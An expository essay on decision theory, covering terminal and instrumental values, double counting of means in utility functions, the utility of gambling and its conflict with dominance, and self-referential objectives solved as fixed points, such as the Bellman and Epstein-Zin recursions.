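# Terminal and instrumental values in utility functions, and objectives that refer to the agent's own estimates

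## Why a utility function scores outcomes and not means

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person but possibly a company or a machine, should choose given what it believes and wants. The standard version, expected utility theory, represents beliefs and wants separately. Probabilities represent what the agent thinks each action would lead to. A utility function represents what the agent wants by giving each outcome a number, higher for better. An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, as far as the agent cares. A terminal value is something the agent wants for its own sake. Instrumental value is the worth something has only because of what the agent expects it to lead to. Money, medicine and most other things people call good get their worth this way, from the probabilities and utilities of the outcomes they could lead to.

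People who design objectives do not always keep to this division. An objective is the quantity a system is built or trained to maximize, and it can include a reward for taking a useful step, for being confident, or for expecting good results. An objective is self-referential if its definition mentions the agent's own estimates, expectations or computation. Such an objective may fail to specify a definite quantity, or it may lead the agent to pursue its own mistakes. Some self-referential objectives avoid both problems. The problems are easiest to see by comparison with the ordinary case, so that case comes first.

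### Penicillin, and where instrumental value goes

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, offers about the smallest example that works. Someone's sister has pneumonia, and he can give her penicillin or not. There are two outcomes: she lives, with utility 1, or she dies, with utility 0. If he gives the drug she lives with probability 0.9, and if he withholds it she lives with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that action:

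EU(action) = sum over outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Giving the drug has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3. The rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, so he gives the drug.

Penicillin appears in this calculation as an action and as a condition in the probabilities, but not in the utility function. He may want very much to give her the drug, though only because of the gap between 0.9 and 0.3. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would try hard to keep it away from her, and his utility function would not change. In Yudkowsky's phrase, instrumental values live in the structure of the conditional probability function.

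The sister's life can have terminal value even if saving her somehow leads to a black hole swallowing the Earth. Yudkowsky explains that outcomes in the formalism do not lead to further outcomes. "She recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome with its own low utility, and the value of her life is one term in calculating that utility.

Real planners cannot list every complete future, so they work with intermediate steps. If state B tends to lead to C however B is reached, a planner who wants C can first look for a way to reach B. Instrumental value comes back here as a way to save work. Yudkowsky calls it a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that sometimes fails to hide the details beneath it. In his example, you want to get into your car so that you can drive to the shop for chocolate, but you would not rip the door off with a steam shovel to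 get in, because the car would then be no use for the trip. When B does not lead to C as it usually does, the planner has to discard the stored value of B and recalculate expected utility.

An agent built only to spread its genes would eat even without a terminal value for eating, because starved animals leave few descendants. In the same way, people open car doors without valuing open doors for their own sake. People sometimes argue that such an agent would starve because they forget that a utility function scores outcomes and not means.

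### The type error

Yudkowsky asks readers to treat utility and expected utility as different data types, just as a strict programming language separates whole numbers from decimals and never converts one to the other automatically. Utility is a property of outcomes and expected utility is a property of actions, so they are different quantities even though both are real numbers.

Yudkowsky uses the distinction against a familiar argument for universal selfishness. A philosopher claims that people care only about their own states of mind, so a mother who helps her son really wants the pleasant belief that he is doing well. Someone objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher replies that she still valued that choice above the others because of the importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky responds with an error message to the effect that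 a utility cannot be constructed from an expected utility.

The philosopher's opening claim is about the mother's utility function. If it were true, she would be indifferent between any two futures in which her state of mind was the same, and she would hardly ever die for anyone. The reply is about the expected utility of an action. It is true of every agent that picks the action it rates highest, selfish or not, so it doesn't support the thesis about selfishness. The two claims sound alike only because English uses "value" for both.

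To save her son, the mother has to imagine him alive, but that doesn't make this state of mind her goal. It would be her goal only if her utility function gave a high score to futures in which she imagines him alive, whether or not he is.

Yudkowsky declares the two types incompatible at the outset, so the error follows partly from his own rules, and someone else could write a language with looser ones. The order of calculation would still be a problem in such a language. Expected utilities are calculated from the utilities of outcomes. If the utility of an outcome also depended on the expected utility of the action that produced it, neither could be calculated first. One would have to look for a fixed point, a value that comes out unchanged when put into the right-hand side of the equation that defines it. There may be one such value, several, or none. The utility of gambling, meaning a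 taste or distaste for the risk itself, raises this difficulty.

### What the theorems take as given

None of this explains why a sensible agent should have a utility function in the first place. The usual justification is a pair of theorems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in detail. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published theirs in 1944. It begins with a finite set of outcomes and an agent who has preferences over lotteries, which are gambles that yield those outcomes with stated probabilities. The preferences have to meet four conditions:

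- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

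If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as on a temperature scale. Suppose you would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam, and you like Bangkok for certain exactly as much as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 0.75. If you change the scale so that Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok must have utility 4.

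A lottery specifies the probability of each outcome, but most real choices don't. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem handles such choices by starting from acts. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, where states are the things the agent is uncertain about and cannot control. For example, "go out without an umbrella" assigns a wet walk to rain and a comfortable one to no rain. If an agent's preferences over all such acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a unique probability function over states, which represents the agent's beliefs, and a utility function over outcomes. Preferences can reveal beliefs in this way because, for instance, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely.

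Savage's axiom of State Neutrality requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the state in which they occur. For anyone who likes lemonade better on hot days, "I drink lemonade this weekend" fails as an outcome unless the description includes the weather. "She was given penicillin" fails in the same way, because its value depends on whether the drug works against her infection. "She lives" meets the requirement, at least for a brother who cares only about her survival. The value of a means typically depends on facts the agent may be unsure of, and Savage's system represents that uncertainty in the probabilities.

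Expected utility also measures the value of information. Gathering information is worthwhile when gathering it and then choosing has higher expected utility than choosing now. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser will always seek free evidence that may bear on the decision, even if its utility function has no term for curiosity.

Both theorems start from a set of outcomes that someone has already described, and neither determines what the descriptions should include.

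### Counting the same good twice

Suppose someone adds a bonus of 0.2 to the utility function whenever the sister receives penicillin, because the drug is so useful. At first the bonus does not change the decision, because giving the drug now scores 1.1 instead of 0.9 and withholding it still scores 0.3. Then new evidence shows that the infection is resistant and the drug has side effects, so the sister would survive with probability 0.3 if she gets it and 0.35 if she does not.

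| Survival with the drug / without it | Plain agent: give | Plain agent: withhold | Agent with bonus: give | Agent with bonus: withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 / 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The plain agent withholds the drug. The agent with the bonus keeps giving it, because it assigns giving the drug an expected utility of 0.5 and withholding it 0.35, and so lowers the sister's chance of survival by five percentage points. It has updated its probabilities and knows that the drug now does harm. But the bonus, which summarized an older belief about bacteria, is part of the utility function, so evidence doesn't change it. The agent will stop giving penicillin only once it estimates that the drug lowers her chance of survival by more than twenty percentage points, which is what the bonus is worth in the utility function.

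The bonus can also do harm when nothing has gone out of date. Suppose the drug raises survival from 0.30 to 0.35, and the family counts its high price as a loss of 0.1. The plain agent scores buying the drug at 0.25 and withholding it at 0.30, so it withholds the drug. The agent with the bonus scores buying at 0.45 and buys it. This agent has counted the improvement in survival twice, once through the probabilities and again through the bonus, and the improvement wrongly outweighs the price.

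Decision analysts, who help organisations with large choices, have a working rule against this mistake. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, Keeney separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve a fundamental one. For a pipeline, following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents. Accidents matter because they can kill people, damage the environment and stop the pipeline running, which affects repair costs and revenue. Keeney's rule is to score the alternatives only on the fundamental objectives, because including the means objectives would be double counting. An analyst who gave points both for fewer accidents and for fewer deaths would overrate a safe route by the amount the two overlap.

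Keeney still tells decision makers to ask how they could better achieve every objective on the list, including the means, because this is a good way to find alternatives nobody had thought of. To separate means from ends, he has them ask why they care about each objective. If the answer is another objective on the list, the first is at least partly a means.

An end in one decision frame is a means in another, according to a chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*. A maintenance team may reasonably treat "keep the pipeline running" as its end. The company that employs the team should treat it as a means, because a running pipeline serves the company only while it makes money. Bonuses for subgoals are common in machine learning because they are similarly convenient. Some of them leave the best course of action unchanged, but the penicillin bonus changes it.

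### Jeffrey's alternative

Not everyone accepts that outcomes and actions need separate kinds of score. In the theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, the objects of desire are propositions, that is, ways the world might be, and these are also the objects of belief. An act is just a proposition that the agent has the power to make true. Every proposition has a desirability, which is the average of the desirabilities of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is given that it is true:

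Des(p) = sum over i of Des(p_i) × P(p_i | p)

where the p_i are mutually exclusive and between them cover p. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, uses the gloss "news value": the desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news would be. Applied to the sister, the formula gives "I give her penicillin" a desirability of 0.9, the same number as before.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, that Jeffrey does not distinguish desirability from expected desirability, because each p_i can itself be split into finer possibilities and evaluated by the same rule. So if Jeffrey is right, penicillin does have a score of the same type as survival, and Yudkowsky's error message does not appear.

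What happens to the difference between means and ends? It moves. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, draws the line between basic and derived desires. Someone who wants a hammer in order to hang a picture has a derived desire, which rests on a belief about hammers. Wanting a headache to stop is usually basic. Schwarz then defines an agent's concerns as the propositions that settle everything the agent ultimately cares about, and calls the utility function restricted to these the intrinsic utility function. His example is someone who cares about exactly two things, being free from pain and being admired:

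| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| Free from pain | 5 | 0 |
| In pain | 1 | −5 |

The utility of simply being in pain depends on what the person believes, although these four numbers do not. If he thinks that he would be admired with probability 0.1 given that he was in pain, pain scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. If he thinks the probability is 0.9, it scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If he also believes that people who are free from pain are never admired, freedom from pain scores 0 and he will prefer pain, without any change in his basic desires. Any set of beliefs can be combined with any intrinsic utility function, and Jeffrey's formula then gives the utilities of less specific outcomes, such as being in pain.

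In this scheme, derived desires are a slightly broader category than instrumental ones. Suppose you have two concerns. The desirability of the proposition that one or the other is true is an average that depends on your beliefs, so a desire for it counts as derived, even though its truth isn't a means to either concern.

Jeffrey's theory therefore does not justify the penicillin bonus. When the evidence changes, the derived desirability of giving the drug falls automatically from 0.9 to 0.3. Adding the bonus would require raising the intrinsic utility of every concern in which the sister received penicillin, which would create the same excess in a value that evidence does not change. The rival theories agree on this but disagree about which objects are assigned a number.

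Jeffrey's theory is more flexible than Savage's, but the corresponding theorem, proved by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, is weaker. The same preferences may fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. Someone who sees only an agent's preferences may therefore be unable to tell how much of a desire comes from belief. Economists have traditionally distrusted talk of beliefs and desires that choices do not reveal, and have mostly stayed with Savage. The philosopher James Joyce finds the weaker result more realistic, since he sees no reason why reasonable conditions on preference should completely determine a person's beliefs. He notes that those who want a unique probability function can get one by placing conditions directly on belief.

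### Can a means become part of the outcome?

An outcome includes whatever the agent cares about, and people care about how a result comes about as well as the result itself. In Schwarz's textbook, Emily picks a red mug over a blue one more or less at random, then refuses £1 to swap. Her choices are inconsistent if her utility depends only on which mug she has, but not if it also depends on whether she gives up something she already owns. Moral philosophers treat lying the same way. They add "and I lied to get it" to the description of every outcome that a lie would produce, so that an agent who maximises expected utility can refuse to lie. If these moves are legitimate, as they seem to be, it is hard to see what stops someone from adding "and she received penicillin" to the outcomes and calling the extra utility a terminal value.

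The standard test case is a puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais, in which one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. The first choice is between a certain $2400 and a gamble in which ticket 1 pays nothing, the next 33 tickets pay $2500 and the remaining 66 pay $2400. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain $2400 in the first choice and the chance of $2500 in the second. Within each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so under Independence they should make no difference, and no utility function over sums of money fits both preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher John Broome responds by redescribing the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2400 may be worse than simply getting nothing, because of the regret. If these count as different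 outcomes, the preferences no longer conflict with the theory.

Whatever someone chooses, a sufficiently fine description of the outcomes will make the choices consistent, so requiring consistency gives no guidance. One solution is to restrict the descriptions, and Schwarz quotes two proposals for doing so in a blog post. Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Johan Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between having either for certain. Schwarz rejects both rules, arguing that even if rationality requires indifference between x and y, we can imagine an agent who irrationally prefers x. His objection seems right if the aim is to describe what such an agent wants, since a model that merges x and y can't represent the preference. It has less force if the aim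 is to say what the agent ought to do, but then the theory needs a prior account of which preferences are rational, and the axioms were meant to avoid relying on one.

Others accept that expected utility theory rules nothing out and use it to organise what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires. That is coherent, but we can then no longer use the theory to show that anyone has made a mistake.

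Savage's version has a further problem. It requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, and some assignments become stranger as outcomes include more detail. If outcomes mention the drug, one act must yield "she lives after penicillin" when the infection is treatable and "she dies without penicillin" when it is resistant. A brother who cannot tell the two infections apart cannot perform this act, but the theorem still requires him to rank it against the others.

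Suppose we redescribe the outcomes to include whether penicillin was given, and the agent with the bonus assigns a utility of 1.2 to "lives after penicillin", 0.2 to "dies after penicillin", 1 to "lives without it" and 0 to "dies without it". This agent maximises expected utility over those four outcomes without violating any axiom, so double counting is not an inconsistency under the theorems. It is a mistake relative to the purpose of the bonus, and recognising it requires knowing or finding out why the bonus is there. Yudkowsky suggests asking "Would you do X if Y", with a Y that cuts the usual connection between the means and the end. If the brother says he would still want to give a drug he knew to be useless, he has an unusual terminal value. If he says he wouldn't, the 0.2 should never have been in his utility function.

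The test is hard to apply to people's own values. As Yudkowsky admits, people do not know their values very well, and they cannot list the chain of reasons behind each one. The test is easier to apply to an objective designed for a machine, since the designer can usually say why they added a term.

### Reward and long-run value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores, makes the same division over time. At each step the agent acts, its situation changes, and it receives a number called the reward. The long-run value of a situation, written V, is the expected sum of rewards from that situation onwards, with later ones usually discounted. Reward corresponds to utility, and long-run value to expected utility. The rewards are given, and long-run value follows from them, how the world works, and how the agent behaves.

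Adding up discounted amounts makes a substantive assumption about what an agent wants. In *Separability*, a later chapter of his textbook, Schwarz shows that it requires two conditions. The agent's ranking of what happens on some days must not depend on what happens on the others, and adding the same extra day to the start of two histories must not reverse the preference between them. A person who enjoys a glass of wine now and then, but not daily, violates both conditions, and this doesn't seem irrational. A designer who uses a discounted sum must either describe the rewards finely enough to capture such preferences or leave them out.

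Long-run value obeys a relation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. All the rewards from now on consist of the next reward plus everything after it, and everything after it is what the long-run value of the next situation measures. For a given way of behaving, therefore,

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

where s is the present situation, r the next reward, s′ the situation that follows, γ the discount factor (a number between 0 and 1), and E the average over what might happen.

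V appears on both sides, so the equation is self-referential, but this is harmless. Suppose a situation never changes and gives a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9. The equation is then V = 1 + 0.9V, and its only solution is 10. This is a fixed point, because putting 10 into the right-hand side gives 10. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to a wrong guess of 20 gives 19, then 18.1, then 17.29, and the distance from 10 shrinks by a tenth each time. The discounting is essential, because with γ = 1 the equation would be V = 1 + V, which has no solution.

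The agent seldom knows V, so it uses a value estimate, V̂, which is its current guess at long-run value. The estimation error is the true value minus the estimate, so an agent that guesses 20 in the example has an error of −10. Many learning methods improve V̂ by moving it towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation, much as the sequence above improves the guess of 20. These updates can remove the errors because changing V̂ does not change the rewards.

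Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model writes an answer, and a person, a program or another model scores it. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more probable.

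## Valuing a gamble, or one's own expectations, for its own sake

In every calculation so far, a gamble has been worth the average utility of its possible outcomes. Some people seem to care about the gamble itself as well. *A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling* (Le Menestrel, 2001) repeats an example from the economist Jacob Marschak. Many mountain climbers enjoy danger but don't want to die. A climber might prefer a route with a 95% chance of survival to routes with an 80% or 100% chance. If survival and death are the only outcomes, no utility function fits both preferences, because preferring 95% to 80% implies that survival has a higher utility than death, while preferring 95% to 100% implies the opposite.

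A person who gets less utility from each extra pound than from the one before will turn down a fair bet. The utilities of the sums fully explain this caution. A utility of gambling would be an additional value placed on the gamble itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered the idea in 1944 and wrote that a "specific utility of gambling" could not be formulated "free of contradiction on this level", but they did not spell out the contradiction. In *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004) think that von Neumann and Morgenstern may have foreseen a conflict with a very basic requirement of rationality, and prove that the conflict exists.

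### Separate scores for gambles and sure things

The obvious way to write down a taste for risk is to subtract a cost of gambling, which is negative for people who enjoy it. A person then prefers a sure outcome x to a gamble P when

W(x) ≥ W(P) − C(x, P)

where W is expected utility and C is the cost. Without some restriction on C, this is empty. Whatever the person chooses, even if the choices go round in a circle, some C makes the inequality agree with them. The psychologist Amos Tversky complained in 1967 that the approach gave no testable predictions.

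Diecidue and colleagues therefore let the cost depend only on the sure outcome. Their model has two functions on outcomes, u and v:

- a sure outcome x scores v(x);
- a gamble that yields x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ scores p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

A gamble here must have at least two different outcomes with positive probability. The person dislikes gambling if v is above u, enjoys it if v is below u, and follows ordinary expected utility theory if the two are equal. The model departs only slightly from that theory, since the person still obeys Independence whenever every option is risky.

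This small change is enough to explain the choices in Allais's puzzle. Suppose someone has $10,000 in the bank, values a sure gain of x dollars at v(x) = ln(x + 10,000) − ln(10,000), and takes 5% off every utility in a gamble, so that u = 0.95v. A 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.59 and an 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.48, so he chooses the first. Adding an 89% chance of $1 million to both options raises the first to 4.49 and turns the second into a certain $1 million. The deduction doesn't apply to a sure gain, so the second scores 4.62 and he switches to it. Many people do the same in experiments.

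The same man also prefers a certain $1 million to a coin toss that pays $1 million on heads and $1.1 million on tails, because the certain million scores 4.62 and the toss scores 4.43. This choice is much harder to defend, since the toss could not leave him with less money.

### The dominance theorem

His choice violates stochastic dominance, which requires that replacing one of a gamble's possible outcomes with a better one never makes the gamble worse. Diecidue and colleagues show that anyone who fits their model and respects stochastic dominance has no utility of gambling.

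1. Take any outcome x for which there is a better outcome y. Consider the gamble that yields y with probability p and x otherwise. By dominance it is at least as good as x for certain, so p·u(y) + (1 − p)·u(x) ≥ v(x).
2. Let p shrink towards 0. The left-hand side approaches u(x), so u(x) ≥ v(x).
3. Now take an outcome z that is worse than x, and the gamble that yields z with probability p and x otherwise. By dominance it is no better than x for certain, so p·u(z) + (1 − p)·u(x) ≤ v(x). Letting p shrink again gives u(x) ≤ v(x).
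4. So u(x) = v(x) for every outcome that has something better above it and something worse below it.
5. If x is the best outcome of all, only step 3 applies, and v(x) could be higher than u(x). But x already beats every gamble that might yield something worse, so lowering v(x) to u(x) changes no preference. The worst outcome works the same way in reverse.

The proof requires only that the score of the gamble approaches u(x) as p approaches 0, not that people average u correctly. The result therefore extends to most alternatives to expected utility theory, including prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities before using them.

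The trouble is that, in this model, the whole thrill or dread arrives as soon as there is any risk, however tiny, and the advantage of the dominating option can be made smaller than this jump. This proof would not apply to a feeling that faded as the risk faded, but preferences shaped by such a feeling might still violate dominance in some other way. For example, suppose a person scores gambles on money by their average minus 0.02 times their variance. A free ticket with a 10% chance of winning 100 has an average of 10 and a variance of 900, so it scores −8, and the person would rather have nothing, which scores 0.

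The example that Diecidue and colleagues give for the enjoyment of risk comes from roulette. The wheel has the numbers 0 to 36, and zero counts as neither odd nor even. Some people in casinos put a stake X on odd and an equal stake X on even. On 36 of the 37 numbers they get back exactly the 2X they put down, and on zero they lose it all. They can never come out ahead. Suppose money is worth its face value to such a player when there is no risk, so v(x) = x, and any gamble adds a constant joy of 1, so u(x) = x + 1. Then betting scores

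(1/37)(1 − 2X) + (36/37)(1) = 1 − 2X/37

and not betting scores 0. The player bets as long as X is below 18.5. With a stake of 5 the bet scores 0.73, although not betting dominates it.

This player has arguably not made a mistake, since he loses 0.27 on average and gets a joy that he values at 1. Diecidue and colleagues allow that treating gambling itself as a benefit or drawback can be reasonable if something concrete lies behind it. A risky deal may need a contract that a sure one doesn't, or a person may want to settle his plans and stop thinking about small uncertain gains. He then violates dominance only in a narrow sense, because the comparison left out the contract or the thinking. Counting the effort of thinking raises its own difficulties, but the general point seems right. The theorem is damaging when the outcomes already include everything the person cares about, because then the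 man who refused the coin gave up a chance of $100,000 for nothing.

Dominance also depends on which outcomes count as "better", and it assumes that people rank outcomes the same way whether or not there is risk. Han Bleichrodt and Jose Luis Pinto found that people do not always do so. Their participants preferred death to a severely impaired state after a stroke, but they preferred a gamble with a 75% chance of full recovery and a 25% chance of the impaired state to one with the same chance of recovery and a 25% chance of death. Dominance has no natural definition for such preferences.

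### Putting the thrill into the outcome

The most popular reply is to redescribe the outcomes. "I had an exciting evening and lost nothing" differs from "I stayed at the bar and lost nothing", so a player who prefers the first isn't choosing a dominated option. Le Menestrel cites the economist Peter Hammond for the view that consequences can include everything relevant to a choice. However, a taste for gambling is especially hard to include among the consequences.

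Le Menestrel tries to attach the attribute "reached by gambling" to sums of money. In Allais's puzzle, the utility function would then have to assign a utility to "$1 million, reached by gambling". Applying Independence to the first pair of options produces an option that yields this outcome with probability 1. That option is impossible, because $1 million received with certainty was not reached by gambling. The label describes the lottery the money came from, so it changes when lotteries are mixed, but expected utility theory requires outcomes that stay the same under mixing.

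This argument is more convincing if the attribute is the presence of real risk than if it is the feeling of excitement. A player at a rigged wheel that always pays him $1 million might be as excited as any other player, as long as he thinks the wheel is fair. For someone who knows about the rigging, "excited and $1 million richer" can then have probability 1. But the player's excitement depends on what he believes, so his utility function now depends on his own beliefs.

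John Harsanyi preferred to leave out the pleasure or displeasure of the act of gambling. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare* (1987), he argues that people often misread von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility functions because they overlook that the theory disregards these feelings. He distinguishes outcome utility from process utility, which depends on how a result comes about. Le Menestrel builds a formal theory along these lines. Each option consists of a process and a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent ranks processes separately from distributions. The only link between the rankings is that if one option is at least as good as another on both counts, the agent must find it at least as good overall.

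Marschak's climber fits this theory. He ranks a 100% chance of survival above 95%, and 95% above 80%, like anyone else. He also prefers risky climbing to safe climbing, and on the 95% route this preference outweighs the extra danger. The theory can be tested, because it implies that someone who turns down a gamble for a certain $1 million only because he dislikes gambling must also turn it down for a larger certain sum. But the theory doesn't specify how much chance of survival a climber would give up for the thrill. When the two rankings conflict, it cannot predict his choice or help him decide how much danger to accept.

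### Keeping dominance and giving up transitivity

Bleichrodt and Schmidt avoid this problem differently in *A Context-Dependent Model of the Gambling Effect*. They also use two utility functions, but the person always applies the same one to both options being compared: v if either option is certain, and u if both are risky. If u and v rank the outcomes in the same order, the person never rejects a gamble that can only bring something better.

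The drawback is that preferences can form a cycle. Let v(x) = √x and u(x) = x, with three options: an even chance of 100 or 0 (P), an even chance of 81 or 9 (Q), and a sure 30.

| Comparison | Function | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | u | 50 and 45 | P |
| Q against 30 | v | 6 and 5.48 | Q |
| 30 against P | v | 5.48 and 5 | 30 |

Someone who holds P would pay a little to swap it for the sure 30, a little more to swap that for Q, and a little more to get P back. Bleichrodt and Schmidt prove that if u and v rank outcomes alike, ruling out such cycles leads back to expected utility theory. So a taste for gambling of this kind violates either dominance or transitivity.

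Their model seems to describe people's choices better than the one with a jump. Very few people choose a dominated option when the dominance is obvious, but the model with a jump predicts such choices exactly when it is obvious. Circular preferences like those in the table do appear in experiments. Neither model is much use as advice, and Bleichrodt and Schmidt point out that people want to correct circular preferences when someone shows them the circle.

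### When utility depends on expected utility

The roulette player got the same joy from every bet. A more natural idea is that people enjoy good prospects more than bad ones. Suppose, then, that the utility of every outcome includes a times c, where c is the expected utility of the action that led to it and a is a fixed number. Let m be the expected utility of the action without this extra term. Averaging over the outcomes gives

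c = m + a·c

This is about the simplest self-referential objective. If a is not 1, the only solution is c = m/(1 − a). For the brother deciding about penicillin, m is 0.9 if he gives the drug and 0.3 if he withholds it.

| a | c if he gives it | c if he withholds it | Repeated substitution, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 | settles on the solution |
| −2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | swings ever more widely |
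| 1 | none | none | grows without limit |
| 2 | −0.9 | −0.3 | grows without limit |

With a = 0.5, repeated substitution for the first action gives 0.9, then 1.35, then 1.575, and the gap to the solution, 1.8, halves each time. In general, each substitution multiplies the distance from the solution by a, so the process converges only if a lies between −1 and 1 or it starts at the solution. With a = −2, a solution exists, but substitution from any other starting value moves further away from it.

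In the last row, where a = 2, the equation has one solution for each action, but giving the drug scores −0.9 and withholding it scores −0.3. An agent that maximised c would therefore withhold the drug from his sister. When a exceeds 1, better prospects always score lower, so a unique solution doesn't guarantee that the objective ranks actions as its designer intended.

When a is below 1, however, savouring one's prospects in this way doesn't change any choice. The extra term multiplies every m by the same positive number, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

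Other rules can fail more completely, by having no solution or more than one. Suppose every outcome of an action scores 1 if c is below 0.5, and otherwise 0. Since all outcomes get the same score, c must be 0 or 1. But if c is 0, every outcome scores 1, and if c is 1, every outcome scores 0, so the rule has no solution. Under the reverse rule, where every outcome scores 0 if c is below 0.5 and otherwise 1, both 0 and 1 are solutions. Nothing in the rule determines which is right, so the agent's score depends on which one it expects.

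The first rule has no solution because it jumps at 0.5. If the score instead fell smoothly from 1 to 0 as c rose from 0 to 1, it would equal c at some point. Continuity on an interval like this guarantees at least one solution, but there can be more. For example, a smooth version of the reverse rule that rises steeply near 0.5 has three.

The standard way to guarantee exactly one solution is to show that the right-hand side is a contraction. This means that putting in any two guesses gives results at most k times as far apart as the guesses were, for some fixed k below 1. There cannot be two solutions, because putting them in would leave the distance between them unchanged. A solution must exist because each step of repeated substitution is at most k times as long as the last, so the steps converge to a single value. Discounting makes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation a contraction,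 with k equal to the discount factor.

### Recursions that work

David Kreps and Evan Porteus (1978) gave economists a sound way to let today's utility depend on expected future utility. In their theory, today's value depends on what happens today and on the expected value of tomorrow, which in turn depends on the day after. If there is a last day, one can calculate backwards from it, so no value is needed before it has been calculated.

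The theory allows a person to care about when she learns an outcome. Suppose a coin flip decides whether tomorrow's value is 0 or 4, and her score today is √z, where z is the value she expects tomorrow to have. If the coin lands today, her score will be √0 or √4, which averages to 1. If it lands tomorrow, she expects a value of 2, so her score today is √2, or about 1.41. She would therefore rather wait. If her score were z² instead, learning today would give an average of 8 and waiting would give 4, so she would rather learn today.

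Both attitudes are common. Pope and Selten (2010), in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, describe someone who pays $2 for a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million. If the main benefit is the hope of winning, a late draw is better. For a business deal, an early answer is usually better, because the owner can borrow against a gain or cut back after a loss. Pope has long argued that the utility of gambling belongs to the period between choosing and learning the outcome, which standard theory omits.

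She and Selten nevertheless reject Kreps and Porteus's theory, because they think the date of the news should matter less and less as one outcome becomes nearly certain. Suppose a gamble's value is the average of u(x, τ), where x is the outcome and τ is the date when the person learns it. As the probability of x approaches 1, this average approaches u(x, τ). If the date must not matter in the limit, u(x, τ) must be the same for every date. Since this holds for every outcome, the date cannot matter for any gamble. As in the dominance theorem, a condition on nearly certain gambles rules out the effect for all gambles.

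The argument works against any theory that averages in this way, but it does not seem to apply to the square-root example. There, a gamble that yields 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise scores 2p if the news comes early and 2√p if it comes late, and the late score isn't an average. The difference is 0.41 when p is 0.5, about 0.01 when p is 0.99, and zero when p is 1.

Without a last day there is nowhere to start the backward calculation, and the fixed point comes back. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin (1989) developed the version that economists use most, particularly to explain the prices of shares and bonds. It defines the value V of a stream of consumption by

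V = [ (1 − γ)·C^(1−ρ) + γ·R(V′)^(1−ρ) ]^(1/(1−ρ))

where C is consumption now, V′ is value next year, and γ is the discount factor. R(V′) is the certain value that the person likes exactly as much as the uncertain V′:

R(V′) = ( E[ V′^(1−α) ] )^(1/(1−α))

The number α measures dislike of risk, and ρ measures dislike of consuming much in one year and little in the next. The theory's main attraction is that it separates the two, which ordinary discounted expected utility forces to be equal.

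Whether this V exists depends on the economy. Suppose consumption grows each year by a random factor G, which always has the same distribution. Then V is a fixed multiple of current consumption, V = kC. Substituting this into the definition and writing w for k^(1−ρ) gives

w = (1 − γ) + a·w, with a = γ·R(G)^(1−ρ)

This is the hope equation again, with 1 − γ in place of m. Because w is a power of a positive number, it must be positive, so there is a solution only if a is below 1. Suppose G is 1.1 or 0.95 with equal probability, ρ is 0.5 and α is 2. Then R(G) is about 1.02. With γ = 0.98, a is 0.990 and w is 1.91. With γ = 0.995, a is 1.005 and w would have to be negative, so there is no solution. A slightly more patient person has no well-defined value for the same prospects, because growth increases the value of the future faster than discounting reduces it.

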